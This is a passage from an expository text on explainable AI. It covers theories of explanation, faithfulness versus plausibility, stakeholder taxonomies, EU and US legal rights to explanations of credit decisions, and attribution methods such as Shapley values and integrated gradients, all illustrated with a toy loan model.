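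Van Fraassen supports that claim with a story about a tower whose shadow spoils tea on a terrace. The owner says the shadow is long because the tower is tall. A housemaid says he made the tower that tall so that its shadow would cover the terrace where he had once declared his love. The height seems to explain the shadow in the owner's account, while the housemaid's account reverses this. Critics reply that the owner's desire for a shadow, not the shadow itself, caused him to build so high. The critics have the stronger argument, because the two accounts answer different questions and neither answer changes with the listener. The same is true of the three questions about B. Once someone states the topic, the contrast and the kind of reason wanted, the correct answer is the same for every reader.

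The audience-relative definition holds despite this, because it doesn't depend on the controversial claim. The audience still determines which question needs an answer and whether they can follow the answer.

*Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* (2024) raises a related objection to the proposal that a method is interpretable if a user can predict its results. If users may use tools, every network counts as interpretable because they can run an identical copy of it, but if they may not, most of modern science doesn't count as interpretable. The paper concludes that interpretability should measure the simplicity of a model's assumptions, regardless of users' skills. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) also ties interpretability to the form of a model rather than to anyone's knowledge of the field.

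Both arguments are about interpretability, and a fixed standard for models is compatible with an audience-relative standard for explanations. Specifying which tools the audience has answers the dilemma about tools. B may have a calculator, for example, while the developer has software that displays every hidden unit. The copied network lets someone predict the output without understanding anything. That is a stronger objection to using prediction as a test of understanding than to mentioning the user in the definition.

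### Limits on relevance

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* (1987) that if the questioner decides what counts as a reason, perhaps anything could. For any two true statements, $A$ and $P$, one can choose a contrast class in which only $P$ is true and invent a relevance relation that $A$ alone bears to $P$ and its alternatives. "Because $A$" is then the only answer to "why $P$?" They concluded that on van Fraassen's theory "almost anything can explain almost anything", a line that Lloyd and Anderson quote in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993). In Kitcher and Salmon's example, if the relevance relation is the influence of the stars, a true description of the planets' positions would answer the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 and not on some other day that year.

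Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen limits relevance in two stages. Accepted science determines which factors could be relevant, and the context then selects from those. Since accepted science excludes astrology, a scientist should reject the question about Kennedy rather than look for a better answer.

This blocks the example, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it makes a scientific explanation little more than one that uses accepted science in an accepted way. That doesn't help when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something. Kitcher and Salmon also argue that any limit strong enough to block such examples would commit van Fraassen to the view that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe, which he doesn't want to accept.

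For machine learning the problem is easier, because anyone with access to a model can experiment on it. Suppose a branch manager tells B that the model gave a low score because B applied on a Tuesday. The model has no input for the day, and running it on Wednesday would give 0.5 again. The day is irrelevant whoever asks and whatever they believe. A definition of explainability can therefore require that the reasons affect the model's output, without settling what relevance means in science generally. Experiments on the model won't answer questions about the bank, though, such as why it chose a threshold of 0.8.

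### Plausible falsehoods

An explanation can mention only relevant inputs and still misdescribe how the model used them. If the audience finds it clear, it may seem to have succeeded. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) with faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would at least have made the judge suspicious.

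A developer can easily produce such explanations by training a text generator on reasons that people have written, so that it gives similar reasons for each of a model's decisions. The training rewards resemblance to human explanations but does not ensure that the text matches the model's calculations.

The problem is also hard to detect by checking whether an explanation helps people. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights words in a text, supposedly to show which words affected a model's output. When the model is right, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

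They conclude that human judgement should play no part in tests of faithfulness, because people who already understood the model wouldn't need an explanation. That is a little too strong, since a developer could check a claim about the one-unit loan model by hand. But for a large network, they are right that readers can't tell from an explanation alone whether it is faithful.

A defender of the audience-relative definition can reply that the judge only seems to understand the model. On this reading, understanding has to be of something true, so requiring the recipient to understand already excludes falsehoods. This is a good reply, but it means that the audience alone can't decide whether an explanation succeeded. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues contradict this by making clarity depend completely on the audience. It would be safer to add truth as a separate requirement.

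Researchers still have no settled way to check that requirement. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), they can't observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect measures that make different assumptions and whose results can vary between tasks and models.

### When explainers have their own interests

The dictionary entry mentioned someone who gives the details or reasons. Barredo Arrieta's group replaced that person with a model, which removed the party who decides what to tell the audience. In the loan case that party is the bank, which may not want what B wants.

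In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg draw on Miller's work to list what people use explanations for: learning, checking whether the explainer has understood, teaching, assigning blame, and justifying and persuading. A refused applicant may want to know who or what is to blame, while the bank would like to justify its refusal. The paper treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer, not a property of the explanation, and calls pursuing plausibility an ethical issue.

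Requiring the explanation to be true doesn't remove the conflict. B's total fell 0.3 short of the threshold, so any increases in income and savings that add up to 0.3 would have changed the decision. The bank could truthfully write that B needed 0.3 more in savings, or that B needed 0.3 more in income. Suppose part-time workers rarely reach the higher income, and the bank is worried about complaints of discrimination. It then has a reason to mention only savings. The letter would be true, relevant and easy to understand, but it would steer B away from complaining of discrimination.

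People prefer one or two reasons, which makes this easier because somebody has to leave the rest out. In the loan model, the bank could cover every option by saying that income and savings together were 0.3 too low. A network with hundreds of inputs can seldom be explained in one such sentence, and the explainer has many more true reasons to choose from. One remedy is to fix the rule for choosing reasons before anyone applies. Another is to let an auditor run the model and look for reasons that the bank left out. Both take the choice away from the bank, which a clearer letter would not do.

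Disclosing more to one audience can be unfair to others. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that outsiders who can explain a model's inner relations may compromise the privacy of the data behind it, so an audience's wish to understand is only one of the interests to consider.

### Faithfulness for everyone, intelligibility for someone

The objections suggest revising the definition to require that an explanation be faithful whoever receives it and intelligible to the audience it addresses. The full list of weights is not intelligible to B. The rule that the bank lends only to people with an income of at least 0.8 is intelligible but not faithful, because savings count too. "Your income and savings were 0.3 too low together" is both faithful and intelligible to B.

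Faithfulness still depends on whether the question is about the model's behaviour or its mechanism, but once that is clear, it does not depend on the audience. The score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ could come from the network or from a spreadsheet that adds two cells and caps the total, and every applicant would get the same result either way. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. On that assumption, the same explanation must apply to both the network and the spreadsheet. But the developer's answer about the hidden unit is true of the network and false of the spreadsheet, which has no hidden units.

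Simplification is a harder problem because an explanation of a large network has to leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and to decide when an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful for a particular task or kind of input. But how faithful an explanation needs to be may depend on its purpose.

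The loan model is a small example of this. The statement that the model adds income to savings and the bank approves at 0.8 leaves out the cap at 1. Because the cap is above the threshold, the statement still gives the right decision for every possible applicant, so B doesn't need to know about the cap. But the statement is wrong for a developer who wants to know why A's score stays at 1 when A's savings rise, because it gives A a score of 1.5.

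Sokol and Flach discuss a similar choice between soundness, which is accuracy about a particular case without oversimplifying, and completeness, which is how widely an understanding applies. They say the right balance depends on the observer. Someone who wants light needs to know only that the switch turns on the bulb, while someone who wants to understand other circuits has to know about the current. Scientists similarly simplify when they ignore friction to explain how a ball rolls. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, accepts that explainable AI has had to sacrifice completeness, and even realism, to produce something people can interpret, and defends this as broadly the right approach.

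So the repair has to allow some error, and the amount varies. If $d_q(E, f)$ is how far an explanation $E$ departs from the model $f$ on a question $q$, an adequate explanation for audience $a$ satisfies

$$d_q(E, f) \le \varepsilon_{a,q} \quad \text{and} \quad E \text{ is intelligible to } a$$

where $\varepsilon_{a,q}$ is the error that this audience can tolerate on this question. Nobody has a general way to calculate $d_q$, and the formula only shows where the audience comes in. The size of the error is a fact about the explanation and the model, and it is the same for the bank, B and an auditor. How much error is acceptable depends on what the audience will do with the explanation. This keeps most of the original definition while ruling out the worst falsehoods, since a statement that gives B the wrong reason for the refusal exceeds any tolerance B could reasonably have.

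Someone still has to set the tolerance. The bank has an interest in setting it generously, and B can't judge what a simplified letter leaves out without seeing the model. An auditor who can see both the letter and the model is better placed to set it, but only if the auditor knows why B wanted the explanation.

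## Who the audiences are and what each needs to know

Researchers have tried to define in advance what groups of people want from an explanation, so that a bank or an auditor doesn't have to guess what applicant B wants. Some researchers group people by what they do with a system, and others by what they know or hope to achieve. Different schemes can therefore group the same person with very different people.

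### Six roles in a loan and a diagnosis

Tomsett and colleagues sort people into six roles by their relation to the system. Creators build or own it. Operators enter the data and receive the output, and executors make the decision that the output informs. Decision-subjects are affected by that decision, and data-subjects are people whose personal data was used to train the system. Examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. For example, someone who plans a drive with a phone app is the operator, executor and decision-subject.

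In the paper's loan scenario, the creators are the lender's developers or an outside firm, the applicant is the decision-subject, and earlier applicants are data-subjects. Financial regulators and the ombudsman are the examiners, although the paper lists them as executors, evidently by mistake. The executors are senior staff, who decide in advance what the bank will do with each score. Employees who deal with customers are only operators because they just pass on the result. The officer who tells B about the refusal may therefore not know why the threshold is 0.8.

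In the medical scenario, the software company creates the system, medical staff operate it, the patient is the decision-subject, and a professional body such as the UK's General Medical Council examines it. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who the executor was, and listed both the doctor and the patient. The doctor uses the system's advice to choose treatment options, and an examiner would hold the doctor responsible. But the patient ultimately decides on the treatment, or a parent or legal representative does if the patient can't.

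That seems right, because the doctor decides which treatments to offer and the patient decides which one to accept. The doctor needs to know whether the recommendation is reliable for this patient. A terminally ill patient may be choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one, and needs to know how each treatment would affect both length of life and comfort.

The roles also differ in whether people need reasons for outputs or information about the system itself. Creators and examiners need both, while executors mostly need reasons. Data-subjects usually never see an output, so only information about the system helps them. For example, a past borrower may be considering asking the bank to delete their records. If the model compares each applicant with similar past borrowers, deletion changes it immediately. A neural network keeps the weights it learned until somebody retrains it,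 which the borrower may want to know before asking. Examiners also need the explanation they get for an old decision to be identical to the one the system gave at the time. This can take a lot of resources if the model keeps learning from feedback.

### Nine goals and the people who have them

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues name five audience profiles: domain experts and other users of the model; data scientists, developers and product owners; people affected by the model's decisions; managers and executives; and regulators. They find that all five need to understand the model and comply with regulation. They also collect nine goals from the literature and give the main audiences for each. The last column of the table below counts the works they cite for each goal.

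| Goal | Meaning | Main audiences | Works cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected users | 9 |
| Causality | Hints of cause and effect that researchers can then test | Domain experts, managers and executives, regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Knowing the model's limits and how to reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
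| Informativeness | Information that connects the model's output to the user's own decision | All | More than 100 |
| Confidence | Assurance that the model is stable and reliable | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Revealing bias and unfair treatment | Affected users, regulators | 14 |
| Accessibility | Letting non-experts help to improve or develop the model | Product owners, managers, affected users | 31 |
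| Interactivity | Letting users adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, affected users | 8 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowing what private information the model has captured | Affected users, regulators | 1 |

The counts reflect what researchers chose to write about, so they are poor evidence of what the audiences want. Privacy has only one citation, but bank customers probably care about it more than that suggests. The links to audiences are also rough. Developers are named only under confidence, but they also need to consider fairness to do their job well.

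Knowing a person's goal is also not enough for the bank to decide what to put in a letter. If B wants to know whether the model treats part-time workers fairly, explaining B's own refusal can't answer the question, because the answer depends on how other applicants fared.

Langer and colleagues keep the five profiles under simpler names: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. A deployer, such as a hospital manager who introduces a diagnostic tool, decides where to use a system. Langer and colleagues replace the nine goals with 29 "desiderata", their word for what people want or demand from a system. Users want a usable system and enough understanding to trust it neither too much nor too little. Developers want to check that the system works and improve its performance, while affected parties want fair and ethical treatment. Deployers want a system that staff accept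 and that complies with the law. Regulators want a trustworthy system and want to know whom to hold accountable for mistakes. Where a paper didn't name the group behind a desideratum, Langer and colleagues assigned one on "mostly common-sense" grounds. For instance, they assign privacy to users, although the data in a loan application belong to the applicant, who is an affected party.

They also distinguish between having something, such as a fair decision, and being able to tell that one has it. An explanation might let B find out whether the bank's model is fair, but it doesn't make the model fair. It does make the model more usable, since a loan officer who understands the outputs can work with them more easily. Affected people like B are in a weaker position than users because they want a fair decision, and an explanation provides only evidence about whether they got one.

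### People inside and outside the company

*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), from the same research group as the six roles, sorts people into four communities with different motives. Developers want to test and debug applications, and theorists want to understand how deep networks work in general. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and politicians, want assurance that systems are fair and accountable. Users want help deciding whether to act on an output or justifying what they did. According to the paper, the first three communities write most of the literature on explainability and users write very little.

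The user community in Preece and colleagues' scheme is very broad. If an insurer uses a model to price policies, the employee who runs it, the company's director and the clients are all users, even though the director and the clients want opposite things from the price. Preece and colleagues partly concede the problem in a footnote. They say that decision-subjects may belong with the users or the ethicists depending on how empowered they feel, so a person who files a complaint would move from the users to the ethicists.

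For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies and identified three roles. Builders design and test models. Breakers look for faults, and include domain experts, product managers and auditors concerned with legal compliance. Consumers, such as doctors and bank representatives, use the finished model. Auditors' needs can matter from the start of a project, when some builders and auditors in heavily regulated industries write a document that explains every input and why using it poses no legal risk.

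Refused applicants have no role of their own in this scheme and appear only as customers whom a bank representative has to answer. One interviewee in finance said sales representatives are often even more curious than customers about why the bank refused a loan. But 17 of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, whom the researchers found through contacts and referrals, and none spoke as a refused customer. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how builders see other people's needs, but not of what applicants want.

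McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), who come from safety engineering, give outsiders much more attention in *Artificial intelligence explainability*. They distinguish end users, such as car drivers, who operate the system that affects them, from prediction-recipients, such as mortgage applicants, who don't operate it. Their eight classes also include accident investigators, insurers, and lawyers and the courts. Timing matters more for these groups. A regulator needs to understand a self-driving car before approving it, and an investigator after a crash.

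McDermid and colleagues also point out that explanation methods don't provide justifications. A method can show that a model gave savings a large weight. The model did so because that weight produced accurate results in training, judged by data and measures that people chose. An investigator who wants to know whether the weight was reasonable has to examine the model as well as question those people.

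### Position is not expertise

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beyond Expertise and Roles* that a person's position doesn't reveal what they know and what they need, though schemes like these often assume it does. A doctor and a patient can both be consumers of a diagnostic model and make decisions with it, but the doctor knows far more about medicine. An auditor may want to inspect individual cases in as much detail as a developer does, but with much less knowledge of machine learning. People in different roles can also share a need. For example, refused applicants, lawyers, judges and activists may all want to contest decisions.

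People can be expert in different things, so ranking them from novice to expert doesn't solve the problem. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe knowledge in two dimensions. The first is the type of knowledge, which may be formal (theory from textbooks), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (lived experience). The second is what the knowledge is about, which may be machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting, which they call the milieu. B may know nothing about neural networks but a great deal about living on irregular wages, which is personal knowledge about the subject of the data. The opposite may be true of a statistician at the bank.

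They describe needs separately, at three levels. Everyone has two long-term goals, to understand the model and to trust it. Below these are seven shorter-term objectives: to improve the model, comply with rules, act on an output, justify an action, find out how one's data are used, learn about a subject, or contest a decision. People pursue these through specific tasks, such as checking how reliable one prediction is or looking for discrimination. The same task can serve several objectives. A loan officer might look for discrimination before acting on a score, and B's lawyer might do so to challenge the refusal.

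The social setting changes what counts as a complete explanation. Suresh and colleagues argue that an account of a loan model is incomplete if it mentions unequal data but leaves out the policies that produced the inequality, such as redlining (denying loans to entire neighbourhoods, often because of the residents' race). That history would matter to an auditor or a campaigner, but in a refusal letter it could leave less room for the figures B needs, so a more complete explanation in this sense isn't always better.

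They tested the framework on 58 papers about interpretability systems or their users. In 23 papers they found people with practical skill in machine learning, and in 15 they found people with formal knowledge of it. The framework can describe differences that a label such as "non-expert" hides, but it is unwieldy. Three kinds of knowledge in three settings give nine combinations, each of which can go with any of seven objectives, and one person can have several kinds of knowledge and several objectives at once.

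The objection is strongest against schemes that infer people's knowledge from their role. It is weaker against Tomsett and colleagues' roles, which describe people's relation to a system and can overlap. Some things also depend on position rather than expertise. An auditor can demand documents that B isn't allowed to see, even if B is the better statistician. It therefore makes sense to identify someone's position first and then ask what they know and want, rather than infer this from their position.

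### The schemes since 2024

In *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2024) start from why people want an explanation and distinguish four perspectives: algorithmic (developers), business (businesses, end users and regulators), scientific (researchers who use models to study people or nature) and social (society). Scientists are a useful addition because they want to learn about the world from a model and may not care about any single decision.

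Calderon and Reichart also looked at what researchers do in practice. They retrieved over 14,000 papers and had a language model pick out about 2,000 relevant ones and label them, with over 90% agreement with human experts. Papers from outside language technology rarely explained a model's internal components. They conclude that people who aren't developers are less interested in those components. But researchers in fields such as healthcare and the social sciences wrote those papers, so the finding may not hold for patients or loan applicants.

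*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) criticises this scheme for grouping businesses with end users, even though their interests can differ, and for including a class called "society" that could include everybody. It also criticises classes based on job titles. Developers, theorists and data scientists may all want to understand the model better, so separate labels can create a false division.

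Dhar and colleagues divide audiences into developers, operators, validators and subjects. Operators are professionals such as doctors and bankers who act on outputs, and validators can include advocacy groups as well as auditors. Each class has a typical level of knowledge. Operators, for example, typically know the field but not the technology, while subjects know little about either. Dhar and colleagues say that people can belong to several classes and that the scheme is only guidance. Even so, assigning knowledge by class repeats the mistake that Suresh and colleagues identified, because a surgeon who becomes a patient still knows medicine.

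Bello, Bello and colleagues (2025) complain in *Explainability in Context* that most explanation methods put technical transparency ahead of the needs of different users. They borrow a distinction between "RED" explanations, which help researchers and developers explore and debug models, and "BLUE" explanations, which serve trust, ethics and law. Their own table of audiences groups lay users, patients, bank customers and affected parties in a single row for end users and society.

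*Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for large language models, the kind behind chatbots, that groups owners with regulators and auditors because all of them want compliance. This grouping is risky because an owner usually wants to pass an audit, while an auditor wants to find out whether the system deserves to pass. The auditor may therefore need to question an explanation that satisfies the owner.

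### Four standard audiences

Most of these classes fit the four standard audiences reasonably well.

| Scheme | Developer | Decision-maker | Affected person | Auditor | No clear place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomsett and colleagues | Creators | Operators, executors | Decision-subjects | Examiners | Data-subjects |
| Preece and colleagues | Developers, theorists | Users | Users, some ethicists | Ethicists | – |
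| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Data scientists, developers, product owners | Domain experts, users | Affected users | Regulators | Managers and executives |
| Hong and colleagues | Builders | Consumers | – | Auditors, a kind of breaker | Other breakers |
| Langer and colleagues | Developers | Users | Affected parties | Regulators | Deployers |
| McDermid and colleagues | Service providers, in part | Expert users, end users | Prediction-recipients, end users | Regulators, investigators, courts | Insurers |
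| Calderon and Reichart | Developers | Businesses | End users, society | Regulators | Scientists |
| Dhar and colleagues | Developers | Operators | Subjects | Validators | – |
| Bello and colleagues | Developers, researchers, designers | Domain experts | End users and society | Regulators | Owners |
| Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues | Researchers, designers, developers | Domain experts | End users | Regulators, auditors | Owners |

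Suresh and colleagues have no row because they reject this kind of sorting.

"User" is the easiest word in the table to misread. Langer and colleagues use it to mean a loan officer, and Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues use it to mean a patient. Hong and colleagues' auditors may work for the company that owns the model, so they aren't always outsiders.

The last column contains two groups that matter in the loan case. Managers, deployers and owners choose the system and often the threshold, so they can count as decision-makers, though their interests may differ from those of the staff who use it. Past borrowers are harder to place because the model learned from their records, but the decision about B doesn't affect them. Of the four audiences, usually only an auditor has a reason to ask questions on their behalf.

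### Where audiences want different things

If the bank published its whole formula, B could game it by borrowing 0.3 from a relative, showing the bank a balance of 0.5 and returning the money after approval. Langer and colleagues give a similar example from recruitment, where explaining a low score on a selection test might let future candidates game the test and make it useless.

This is a good reason to protect inputs that people can fake, but not to keep everything secret. If B gets a better-paid job because the explanation mentioned income, the bank gains a more reliable customer. The bank could also check how long the money had been in the account, which would expose the borrowed balance without hiding the rule.

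Conflicts can also arise within an audience. According to Hong and colleagues, bank representatives want to grant more loans, so they look for explanations they can use to turn a refusal into an approval. The senior staff who set the threshold want loans that people repay. A representative who coaches B through the application serves B's interests, and perhaps their own, at the expense of the bank's.

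The explanation B gets can also affect past borrowers. If the bank explained the refusal by describing in detail a similar applicant who failed to repay, B might recognise a neighbour. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving each role access only to certain kinds of explanation, which would protect personal data and the owner's intellectual property.

Preece and colleagues propose a single explanation with several layers. If a wildlife camera reports a gorilla, the first layer, for developers and theorists, highlights the parts of the image that affected the output. The second, for developers and users, labels those parts as features of a gorilla. The third, for users and ethicists, gives examples showing that the system doesn't mistake people for gorillas. This would help when audiences need different things, but when their interests conflict, someone still has to decide who can see each layer,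 and the system's owner has a stake in that decision.

### What the law owes to whom

Legislators and courts have taken part of that decision away from owners. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) places duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract or with consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

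For years lawyers argued over whether that phrase created a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that such a customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The ruling comes close to requiring an explanation that is both faithful and intelligible.

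The court also held that a controller can't simply refuse to give an explanation it believes would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. That authority or court is in effect an auditor who settles the conflict between the bank and B.

These rights can be weaker when a person takes part in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, decided in December 2023, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But if B's loan officer weighed the application independently, Article 22 would not apply and B's claim to an explanation would be much weaker.

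Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to ask the deployer, the organisation using the system, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including assessing people's creditworthiness, and the decision doesn't have to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 13 protects deployers. It requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions that cover each system's capabilities and limits.

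B's bank can't yet rely on Article 13. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to credit assessment. Article 86 may already apply, because the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026 and the European Commission's original proposal for the amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains it. But the proposal did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Someone who invoked Article 86 today could therefore expect a dispute about whether it applies yet, whereas the GDPR rights already apply.

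In the United States, refused credit applicants have had a right to reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a model made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must either give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The rule's official commentary requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered, and says that giving more than four is unlikely to help. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

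The commentary allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. The lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Suppose people who only just passed at B's bank had an average income of 0.35 and average savings of 0.45. B fell short of them by 0.05 on income and 0.25 on savings, so the letter would list savings first. If the averages for all applicants were 0.7 and 0.3, B's shortfalls would be 0.4 and 0.1, and the letter would list income first. Both letters would be lawful and accurate, and in neither case would the bank have to tell B that another 0.3 of income or savings would have been enough.

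## Attribution: which parts of the input mattered

An attribution method scores each input to a model by how much it contributed to one output. Each score is called an attribution. The scores give a ranking of the inputs, like a refusal letter that lists savings before income because savings counted more against the applicant. Attribution methods work for any model, including ones far too large for a person to read. When the inputs are pixels, software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the picture.

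"Contributed" can mean several things, and each method uses one of those meanings. Applicant A, who has an income of 1, savings of 0.5 and a capped score of 1, illustrates the differences. Most methods measure A's contributions against a reference input called a baseline. Here the baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with no income, no savings and a score of 0, so the methods have to account for a difference of 1 in the score.

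### Gradients and occlusion

Gradient saliency uses the slope of the model at the input:

$$\nabla f(x) = \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}\right)$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the other stays fixed. Training algorithms already calculate derivatives of this kind, so the method takes little computation even for a huge network. The gradient is (1, 1) at B and (0, 0) at A, where the hidden unit is off.

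The zeros correctly describe small changes, but they don't explain why A scores 1 when an applicant with nothing scores 0. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a failure because they require a feature to get a non-zero attribution if the input differs from the baseline only in that feature and the outputs differ. Multiplying the gradient by the input works well for linear models, but it doesn't help here because the result is still (0, 0).

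Occlusion replaces one input with its baseline value and measures how far the output drops:

$$\text{occlusion}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ set to } x'_i)$$

Here $x'$ is the baseline. Without income, A would score $f(0, 0.5) = 0.5$, a drop of 0.5. Without savings, A would score $f(1, 0) = 1$, a drop of 0. The attribution is therefore (0.5, 0), which accounts for only half of A's score. The other half is left out because savings partly make up for the lost income. An applicant with income 1 and savings 1 would get an attribution of (0, 0), since either one is enough for the full score, even though losing both would reduce the score to 0.

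### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this problem by adding the inputs one after another, in every possible order. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group of players. With $N$ as the set of all $d$ inputs and $v(S)$ as the output when only the inputs in the group $S$ are present, the share of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

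The bracket is what input $i$ adds to the group, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before $i$. A has two inputs, so there are two orders.

| Order | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 1$ | $f(1,0.5) - f(1,0) = 0$ |
| Savings, then income | $f(1,0.5) - f(0,0.5) = 0.5$ | $f(0,0.5) - f(0,0) = 0.5$ |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.25 |

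SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies Shapley values to machine-learning models. The main difficulty is the amount of computation, because $d$ inputs form $2^d$ groups. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, which form about a million groups. For models made of decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the tree structure to calculate exact values much faster.

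For other models, KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by regression. It switches inputs on and off, records the output for each group of inputs left on, and fits a sum of one number per input to those outputs. It weights the groups so that the fitted numbers are the Shapley values. For A, the two partial groups have outputs of 1 (income only) and 0.5 (savings only) and carry equal weight. KernelSHAP therefore minimises $(1 - \phi_1)^2 + (0.5 - \phi_2)^2$ while requiring $\phi_1 + \phi_2 = 1$, which again gives $\phi_1 = 0.75$ and $\phi_2 = 0.25$. With many inputs, the software tries only a sample of the groups, so the result is an estimate.

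### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. A point on A's line has income $\alpha$ and savings $0.5\alpha$, which total $1.5\alpha$. Both slopes are 1 until this total reaches the cap, at $\alpha = 2/3$, and 0 from there on. The integral of each slope is therefore 2/3. Income gets $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$ and savings get $0.5 \times 2/3 = 1/3$.

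Software approximates the integral by calculating the gradient at regular steps. With 20 steps, 13 fall before the cap, so A's attributions are 0.65 and 0.325, which add up to 0.975 instead of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is too far off.

Shapley values can also be seen as following paths from the baseline to the input. Adding income first follows two sides of a rectangle, and adding savings first follows the other two. Shapley values average the two paths, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal.

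### The axioms

Supporters of both methods appeal to axioms, properties they think any attribution should have. These properties are largely the same but have different names in the two literatures.

| Property | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| The attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ | Efficiency | Completeness |
| An input that never affects the output gets zero | Dummy | Sensitivity (b) |
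| Attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of their attributions | Additivity | Linearity |
| Interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines get equal attributions | Symmetry | Symmetry preservation |
| If only one input differs from the baseline and the output differs, that input gets a non-zero attribution | Follows from efficiency | Sensitivity (a) |
| Networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | Automatic when $v$ depends only on outputs | Implementation invariance |

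Once $v$ is fixed, Shapley proved, his formula is the only one with the first four properties. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from three properties of their own: the attributions must add up correctly, an input equal to its baseline must get zero, and an input's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input adds at least as much to every group. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients is the only symmetry-preserving method that follows a single path.

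Integrated gradients is unique only among methods that use a single path. Shapley values average over many paths and satisfy the same axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to $x_1$, the smaller input, while Shapley values divide it equally. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes such uniqueness proofs more directly. It says researchers usually conclude that only their own method satisfies all the axioms, but they choose different axioms, none of which it regards as absolutely necessary.

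### Passing the score back through the network

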